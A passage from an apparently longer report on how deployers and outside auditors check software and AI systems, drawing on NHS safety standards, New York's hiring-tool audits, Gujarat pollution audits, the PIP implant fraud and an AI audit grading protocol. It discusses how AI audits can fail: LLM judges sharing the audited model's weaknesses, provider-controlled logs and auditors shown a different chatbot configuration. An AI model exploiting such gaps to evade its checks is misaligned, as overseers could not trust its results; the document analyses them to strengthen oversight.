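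Checks after sale also need funding. In Australia, registration fees pay for surveillance and enforcement, according to ECD Online's *Electrical equipment safety system*, but deployers pay no such fee for their custom evals. The insurer's chatbot probably isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so no authority would have a reason under the Act's high-risk rules to repeat the 60 test cases.

Checking a public chatbot could be much cheaper than checking kettles. OPSS had to buy about 2,400 items to test 750 models, whereas an inspector could pose as a customer and send thousands of messages to the insurer's chatbot. Rival insurers could do the same, just as some manufacturers test competitors' appliances. Internal systems, such as an employer's recruitment software, are harder to check because an inspector can't obtain their results as a customer.

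The insurer's custom eval therefore meets the condition about traceable suppliers reasonably well, but lacks a clear standard, funded surveillance and a declaration of compliance. A laboratory can later prove a manufacturer's declaration false, while the insurer can launch its chatbot without telling anyone what it tested. If the insurer had to publish its test conditions, pass mark and score, an inspector posing as a customer would at least have a claim to check.

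## Compliance records of hospitals and employers with a duty to assess

Some deployers already have to assess the software they use, or pay someone else to. English hospitals have had national standards for this since 2009, and New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since 2023. Compliance records show how often deployers can produce the required assessment, but not whether the assessment was good. Researchers found few assessments in either place. The reasons are hard to establish because deployers largely decide which software the duty covers.

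### What an English hospital has to assess

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to organisations, such as hospitals, that deploy their products. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains what each involves.

Under DCB0160, the hospital identifies how a product could harm patients when staff install, use, update or retire it. The hospital judges how severe each harm could be and decides how to limit it. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessment. The result is a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the product is safe to use in that hospital.

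Suppose a hospital buys an LLM tool that summarises patient records. In its DCB0129 safety case, the manufacturer might warn that the tool sometimes leaves out an allergy, and recommend that doctors compare each summary with the full record. That advice may not protect patients if the hospital keeps old allergy notes as scanned letters that the tool can't read, or if night staff rarely have time to open the full record. Each hospital therefore needs its own DCB0160 assessment, although a manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers.

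A safety case is broader than a custom eval because it covers staff and procedures as well as the software's output, but the deployer has similar discretion over its quality. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, the standards don't define a good safety case or provide a way to audit one, and safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training.

The legal duty is also weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they write that NHS organisations must not deploy a product without DCB0160 assurance. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, a phrase that usually leaves some room to depart from a standard for good reason. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require full compliance, including from IT suppliers.

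### Counting the safety cases

Nobody collects these assessments centrally. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital technologies they used and how many had each type of safety case. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those reported using a total of 14,747 technologies. A product used at ten hospitals counts ten times, because each hospital needs its own assessment.

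| Documents the organisation holds | Technologies | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety cases | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only (DCB0129) | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only (DCB0160) | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The totals differ between rows because some organisations didn't answer every question. The study's headline figure of more than 10,000 technologies without assurance is therefore an estimate. Organisations reported 5,982 such technologies, and the researchers applied roughly the same share to all 14,747. If organisations that couldn't answer keep worse records, which seems likely, the true number is higher.

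Hospitals had their own assessment for about 22% of technologies (the first and third rows combined) and the manufacturer's for about 26%, so the hospitals' assessments were missing only slightly more often than the manufacturers'.

The original paper and its preprint, *Digitally Unsafe?* (2025), both give a total of 14,747, so that is the correct figure for the 2025 study. A BMJ Group press release about a 2026 follow-up gives 14,848 and counts 211 replies instead of 204. The follow-up may include a few late replies, but BMJ Group doesn't explain the difference. The share without documents is about 70% either way.

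The study also reports that the median organisation, of 147, had fully assured 25.6% of its technologies. The 17.3% in the table is the share across all organisations combined. The two differ because the median counts an organisation with three technologies as much as one with 600. Suppose three hospitals have fully assured 5 of 10 technologies, 5 of 20 and 30 of 300. Their rates are 50%, 25% and 10%, so the median is 25%, but together they have assured only 40 of 330, or 12%. The lower overall figure in the NHS study suggests that organisations with many technologies had assured a smaller share of them.

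Thirteen organisations reported that all their technologies were fully assured. Eight of these were integrated care boards, which plan local services and typically reported about three technologies each. But one fully compliant hospital trust had 50 technologies, so compliance is possible at moderate scale.

### What a missing safety case means

Most of these technologies are probably not AI. The standards cover almost any software that provides information for health or social care, including electronic records and prescribing systems, and the study didn't count AI products separately. The 70% is good evidence of how NHS organisations handle a duty to assess software, but not a failure rate for medical AI.

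A missing document doesn't prove that patients came to harm. In *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, Pavard (2026) argues that staff already know and manage the risks of many older systems, so writing safety cases for those systems now would create paperwork without improving safety. The manufacturer may also have written a safety case that the hospital never requested or didn't keep. One organisation told Oskrochi and colleagues that suppliers should provide the document by default but that nobody records it.

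Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can go unnoticed for years. An error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, affected at least 260,000 people and took seven years to discover. This is strong evidence against the claim that long use shows a system to be safe, but weaker evidence for DCB0160. The error was in how the supplier's software translated medical codes, and a deployer's own risk assessment might well have missed it. A better test would compare the number of incidents at hospitals that had assessed a product and at hospitals using the same product without an assessment.

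The existing safety cases may be poor. The researchers didn't assess their quality, and they know of organisations that filled in a standard template, failed to update the document after a change, or adopted another organisation's safety case without adapting it. Fewer than 17% of the technologies may therefore have had a careful assessment.

More assessments would mean more work for both sides. Two of the study's four authors, Oskrochi and Grimes, work for a consultancy that sells clinical safety services, and Pavard's firm sells help with the same two standards. Pavard's scepticism is a little more persuasive because it goes against this interest, although manufacturers who hire the firm may like to hear that they need fewer assessments.

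### Why hospitals don't do the assessments

NHS organisations disagree about which software the standards cover. Hospital trusts reported between three and 1,115 technologies, and one organisation counted only its five core electronic record systems. Later guidance limits the standards to technology that affects "real-time or near-real-time direct care", but the original DCB0129 specification has no such condition.

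This freedom can distort compliance rates. If a hospital has assessed five systems and thinks the standards cover only those five, it can report 100% compliance. If it accepts that the standards cover 100 systems, its rate falls to 5%, although its patients are no less safe. The insurer's choice of which harms to test can inflate its score in the same way.

For the follow-up in *BMJ Innovations*, the researchers analysed data on safety officers' hours and the written comments in the replies. BMJ Group reports that they found four causes of low compliance: poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, ineffective assessment processes, and treating the safety officer's role as an extra task for someone with another job. These causes come from short comments, not interviews, so they are plausible, but the researchers couldn't measure how much each matters.

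NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. In the original study, the average hospital trust had 107 technologies, or about 82 for each full-time officer. If an officer works 220 days a year, that leaves less than three days a year for each technology, including any new assessment after an update. Comments from the organisations suggest that the true capacity is lower, because most officers have other duties. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of these officers, called the results "alarming but not surprising" in the Digital Health News article *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

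Pavard doubts that hiring more officers would solve the problem, because it takes clinicians away from patients and no published evidence shows that it improves patients' outcomes. Pavard also complains that safety officers across the country keep documenting the same training needs and technical requirements for the same products. Oskrochi and colleagues likewise want trusts to share their assessments. Sharing would save time on the common parts, but each hospital would still have to consider its own problems, such as scanned allergy letters.

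NHS England is now reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them wanted to keep the standards mandatory. Participants also wanted stricter requirements for riskier products, better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. NHS England accepts that the current standards don't deal adequately with the risks of AI.

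The follow-up recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, enforce the standards. Without enforcement, stricter wording would probably achieve little, because so many organisations ignored the existing wording for years. Researchers could discover this only because public bodies must answer freedom-of-information requests. A private insurer doesn't have to, although the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to send impact assessments to an authority.

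### Local checks in American hospitals

Surveys of American hospitals give some idea of how often deployers test a model on their own data. A hospital can test a predictive model by running it on its past patients' records and comparing the predictions with what happened.

According to Healthcare Dive, a 2025 study in the journal *Health Affairs* found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify high-risk patients or help with appointments. Of those hospitals, 61% said they had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. The University of Minnesota, whose researchers led the study, says the results come from 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. These percentages count hospitals, not models, and depend on what each hospital considered a test.

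Hospitals tested more often if they had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger group, Fierce Healthcare reports in *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Those using a model from their electronic records supplier tested less often, although they have more safety reasons to test because they know less about a model they didn't build. Hospitals that build their own models probably test more because they also have the staff to do it.

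The need for such checks has grown as hospitals have adopted more AI. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that the share of hospitals using predictive AI within their electronic records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that generative AI had become even more common, based on a survey of 2,351 hospitals in 2025. Generative tools are harder to check against past records, because records can show whether a patient developed an infection, but somebody has to decide what a good summary of that patient's notes would contain. The 61% covers only predictive models, so it shows little about how hospitals test generative tools.

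### What one hospital found about a sepsis model

The best-known example of a local check concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had access to the model through Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

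In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had many false alarms.

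The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had changed the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order adds little. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

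The Michigan figures therefore can't be used to judge the current version, but they show that a deployer with good records can find a weakness that the vendor's figures didn't reveal. Few hospitals have a university research team to do this, and Epic's new advice makes local testing more important. If each hospital trains its own version, a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work well at another.

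### New York employers decide whether the law covers them

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor, rather than its own staff, check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

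The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial group. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to give an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't ban tools with a ratio below 0.8.

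The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two employers use identical software, but one gives its score 60% of the weight and the other gives the score and a recruiter's opinion 50% each, only the first needs an audit, and an outsider can't see these weights.

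Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. After checking the findings and contacting the employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), including 11 employers with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

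The 95% of employers with no published audit didn't necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, or may have hidden the report deep in their websites. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, which suggests the law had changed at least one employer's behaviour. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so smaller employers may behave differently.

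An employer can also have the audit done and keep a bad result private. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues note that such a case can cost far more than the maximum fine, which they put at $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports they found were below 0.8. In a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Selective publication therefore explains the good results better than unusually fair software does.

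### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine out of 386, because an audit usually contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. The 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues found contained about 30 ratios each.

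Some audits used data that had little to do with how the tool treats applicants. The city's rules allow auditors to use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the "scores" came from a random number generator. Random scores will give every group a similar selection rate whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't detect bias. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a much stricter cut-off than the others.

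Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates a group could have as a result. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the published ratio for women is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the published ratio leaves them out. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

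By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even at 28%, a published ratio just above 0.8 is poor evidence of fairness. Employers can't force applicants to state their race, but they could publish the range of possible values along with the ratio.

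### The city's checks on employers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement system "ineffective". The city's department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same companies.

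The 17 are potential problems, not proven violations, and one company may account for several. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that the problems concern the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement. But DLA Piper gives the same count, and a few borderline judgements could not explain the difference between one and 17. The department had not used its own formal checklist for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

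How the department chose the 32 companies may matter more than what it missed. It took them from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had published an audit. It therefore checked only employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, and employers that had wrongly decided it didn't had little reason to worry about being checked.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find everyone else, and it received very few. Few rejected applicants know enough to complain, and complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

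The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, although Wright and colleagues had written that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

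There is little sign so far that enforcement became tougher in 2026. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warned employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it could, but they reported no new penalties. The city council has passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which requires a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees.

Other states have different rules. Cunningham and Witt report that Illinois has made it illegal since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not the employer has tested for it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the tools but doesn't require a bias audit. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. A good result could therefore help an employer in court, an incentive to test that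 New York's law lacks. But employers also have a reason to run several tests and show the court only the best result, unless the other side can obtain the rest.

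## What third-party audit adds and where it fails

New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but employers choose and pay that auditor. Most companies that need an outside audit do the same. An auditor who depends on clients for future work has a reason to go easy on them. The best evidence on how much this affects audits comes from factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

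*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney gas, and send their readings to the plant and the regulator.

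The system had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the samples.

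The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, selected at random, kept the old arrangement. For the others, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund (45,000 rupees in the first year) instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
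- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

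Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new one, so better firms were not the main reason for the drop.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

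The fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, since those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also high.

### Which part of the reform worked

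Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat checks. If auditors got a higher fee without repeat checks, they could keep the money and invent the readings. If they were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to do the work.

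The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonuses began. Something else may have changed at the same time, however. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors working under the old arrangement became more accurate after a repeat check at one of their plants.

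According to J-PAL, Gujarat has since adopted random assignment across the state, with software assigning the auditors since March 2015 and plants paying a fixed fee. J-PAL reports no results for the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted. Repeat checks take staff and money every year, and a regulator short of either may be tempted to keep the random assignment and drop the rest.

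The experiment also differs from AI testing because Gujarat's rules already specified the pollutants and the limits, and the auditors followed standard methods. The reform improved how auditors ran the test and reported the result, but it gives no evidence that independent auditors choose better tests. Most of the insurer's discretion is in choosing the tests.

The regulator's power probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. An honest report about a chatbot may change little if none of its readers can make the insurer fix the chatbot.

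### Breast implants with a genuine certificate

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval from a notified body to sell its breast implants in the European Union. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* how PIP filled some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. PIP kept the purchases out of its books and falsified invoices. By the time the French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

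TÜV Rheinland's staff visited the implant manufacturer's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never inspected the manufacturer's business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (Schmitt).

TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with extensive documents, and that its legal role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the implants. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

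Here the client deceived the auditor, whereas in Gujarat the auditors were willing to report false readings. A randomly assigned auditor might have believed the same forged paperwork. Testing the implants would have been more useful. If 30% of them contained the wrong gel, for example, a random sample of ten would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of those.

It is less clear whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed a problem in the documents. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, noted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. The court also noted that the auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department, which is hard to reconcile with the German account that they never inspected business records.

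TÜV Rheinland's lawyers argued that finding the gap was complicated because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stocks. The judges disagreed, calling the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

The court rulings have been mixed. In 2021, an appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The 2023 ruling quashed part of that decision because the appeal court had blamed the company for certified implants going back to April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the audit that should have exposed it took place in November 2004. The case then went to the appeal court in Lyon. In two 2024 rulings, French judges again held that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections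 that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

### What the Schmitt ruling required

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what European law required of a notified body.

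The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act with due diligence, and if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensating them to national law.

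The ruling gives notified bodies a reason to follow up warnings, but it offers only weak protection against careful fraud. An auditor who sees only what the client chooses to show may never find the evidence that would oblige them to look further. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers argued that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009, so injuries gave little warning either. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the insurer's test report has no particular reason to ask for the customers' conversations.

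The EU has since replaced the medical devices law at issue in Schmitt and is now considering changes to the newer rules. The TÜV-Verband, the trade association of German testing companies, warns in its press release *Medizinprodukte* that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. In another release, it objects to fewer independent checks and to exemptions from the AI Act. Its members sell these checks, but the PIP case supports its argument for keeping unannounced ones.

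One scandal doesn't show how often notified bodies fail, and they may have turned away dangerous products that the public never heard about. PIP would hardly have been more honest if it had declared its own compliance, so the case supports better outside checks rather than self-declaration.

### What makes an outside audit informative

An audit can fail because the auditor wants to please the client, because the client deceives the auditor, or because an honest and well-informed auditor runs the wrong test. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

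| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Who set the test | What the auditor could check | Who received the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Regulator | Samples taken on scheduled visits | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Regulator | The same, with unannounced repeat checks by colleges | Plant and regulator |
| PIP | Manufacturer | EU law and standards | Documents and premises, with power to make unannounced visits | Manufacturer, while buyers saw only the CE marking |
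| Singapore pilot | Organisers paired firms with deployers | Deployer and testing firm | Whatever access the deployer gave | Deployer and testing firm |

A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors to please clients by assigning them at random and fixing their fees, even if the audited company still pays. Plants in Gujarat now pay for their own audits, but they can't pick a lenient auditor or pay more for a good report.

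To guard against deception, the auditor has to examine the product that customers use. PIP's design file described one gel, but many of its breast implants contained another. An insurer could give its auditor a copy of the chatbot with a stricter system prompt than the live version. The mismatch might be an innocent mistake, if the insurer had updated the live version the week before. The auditor could detect it by sending some of its test messages through the public website without warning the insurer.

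Access to documents and internal components also helps, but only if the auditor uses it. EU law allowed TÜV Rheinland to make unannounced visits and request any information it needed to justify the certificate. An auditor with the same rights over a chatbot could still do no more than read a summary.

Even an honest auditor with full access will produce a misleading result if the deployer supplies all the test cases and leaves out the hard ones. The same could happen under the AI Act, where a notified body begins with the provider's tests. Auditors should at least be free to add cases without the client's approval.

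Publication matters most when no authority receives the result. A New York employer can pay for an audit and keep a bad result private. In Gujarat, the audits went to a regulator that could close a plant, so they could change plants' behaviour without being published. J-PAL also describes a scheme in neighbouring Maharashtra that publishes one- to five-star ratings of large plants' emissions. Early results suggest that publicly rated plants are more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator, but J-PAL does not report whether they pollute less.

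### Grading an audit of the insurer's chatbot

AI auditing adds another complication, because the auditor may use a model with the same weaknesses as the one it is checking. In their September 2026 protocol, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on the party that controls the auditor, the technical components that the two systems share (their "substrate"), and the evidence:

| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
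|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews its own work | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, witnessed by an outsider, that reveal later changes |
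| 3 | An auditor that somebody else appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that also prevent the provider from faking them beforehand |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one serious weakness can produce an undeserved pass. For example, even a fully independent auditor learns little from logs that the client has rewritten.

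Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm to run its custom eval and supplies the 60 messages. The firm gets a 2 for party. If it uses an LLM judge built on the same model as the chatbot, it gets a 0 for substrate. If it also relies on replies exported from the provider's logs, it gets a 1 for evidence. Its overall grade is then 0, the same as a team reviewing its own work would get.

The firm could raise this to 2 by switching to a judge from another vendor, sending the messages itself, and keeping a signed and witnessed record of the replies. That would meet the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk systems. Having a person regrade the replies would also deal with the substrate problem, because a person shares no components with the chatbot. If the provider won't reveal which model the chatbot uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

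None of this improves the 60 messages. If they never mention motor insurance, the audit can still get a 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that "a high grade on a badly designed audit buys only well-attested irrelevance". They want the auditor to state separately what each record covers, whether the test finished, and what it left out. The insurer's audit might then say, "60 messages written by staff, none from customers, none about motor policies", and the auditor could not draw conclusions about anything else.

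The full protocol also has the auditor test the system against a published list of threats. A firm that ran only the insurer's messages would skip that step, so it should not say in its report that it followed the protocol.

Adding LLM judges has limited benefit because their mistakes are correlated. If the mistakes of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, by the correction that Kaur applies to related test cases. An earlier experiment found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

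The protocol's estimates of how well different audits work are based on assumed figures, not measurements. In one example, an outside firm uses the same model family as the audited system. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the auditor's misses then have a shared cause, so the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults that the system itself missed. They also assume that an outside firm reports 90% of what it catches, so it would report 8.9% of those faults.

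The 90% reporting rate looks optimistic for a firm that depends on its client. In Gujarat's old system, about 44% of pollution readings broke the limits, but auditors reported violations in only about 15% of readings, or roughly a third of the true number. Using 35% instead of 90% would lower the estimate from 8.9% to about 3.5%. Pollution auditors in India may be a poor guide to AI testing firms, but the Gujarat figure is based on measured data.

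The overall grade can also mislead. Under the same assumptions, an internal team with entirely different AI tools and secure records reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault, although its overall grade is 1. An outside firm with a 2 in every category reports 45.8% of faults of the types it finds hardest. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades. A deployer with little money might do better to change its judge than to hire an outside firm that uses the old one.

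They also give notified bodies a questionable 3 for party, which is supposed to mean that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor. But PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and contracted with it, which better fits the description of grade 2.

### The Singapore pilot

The Singapore pilot, officially the Global AI Assurance Pilot, is the largest practical trial in this report of outside testing for deployers' applications. It began in February 2025 with participants from Singapore and eight other places. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking and health care. Twelve were for internal users, and most of the 17 had a person in the process, so a wrong answer would not necessarily reach a customer.

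The pilot covered only applications that were already in use or about to be. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the rules also required technical tests of the whole application, so a firm could not just test the underlying model or review the deployer's procedures.

Choosing the tests took considerable work. Besides accuracy, the deployers worried most often about unsafe content and the regulations for their particular use. Nobody had a suitable test set ready, so participants usually built one for the application. Many added attacks, or used simulated conversations to produce unusual cases. They mostly used people and LLM judges to grade the results.

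The AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary to check an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output. An agent might give the right answer after opening files it should never have seen.

The pilot's clearest lesson is that testing firms need help from experts in the deployer's field at every stage. A testing firm can count the errors in the colonoscopy summaries, but a clinician has to decide which ones matter. A firm testing the Malaysian chatbot could run a standard test for offensive language and still miss a reply that people in Malaysia would find offensive. Both tests need someone who knows the setting to help write the test cases and check the grades.

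Independence is difficult because the people who know most about an application often work for the deployer. A hospital's own doctors may know which mistakes are dangerous but also want their project to launch. The testing firm could ask a clinician from another hospital to review the cases. This would cost more, but the clinician would not need to learn how the software works.

The pilot can't show what the deployers would have missed on their own. The organisers did not collect the results, and nobody compared them with a deployer-only test of the same application. For example, if an outside firm found ten faults, the deployer may already have known about nine of them. The pilot also can't show whether a different firm would have reached the same verdict.

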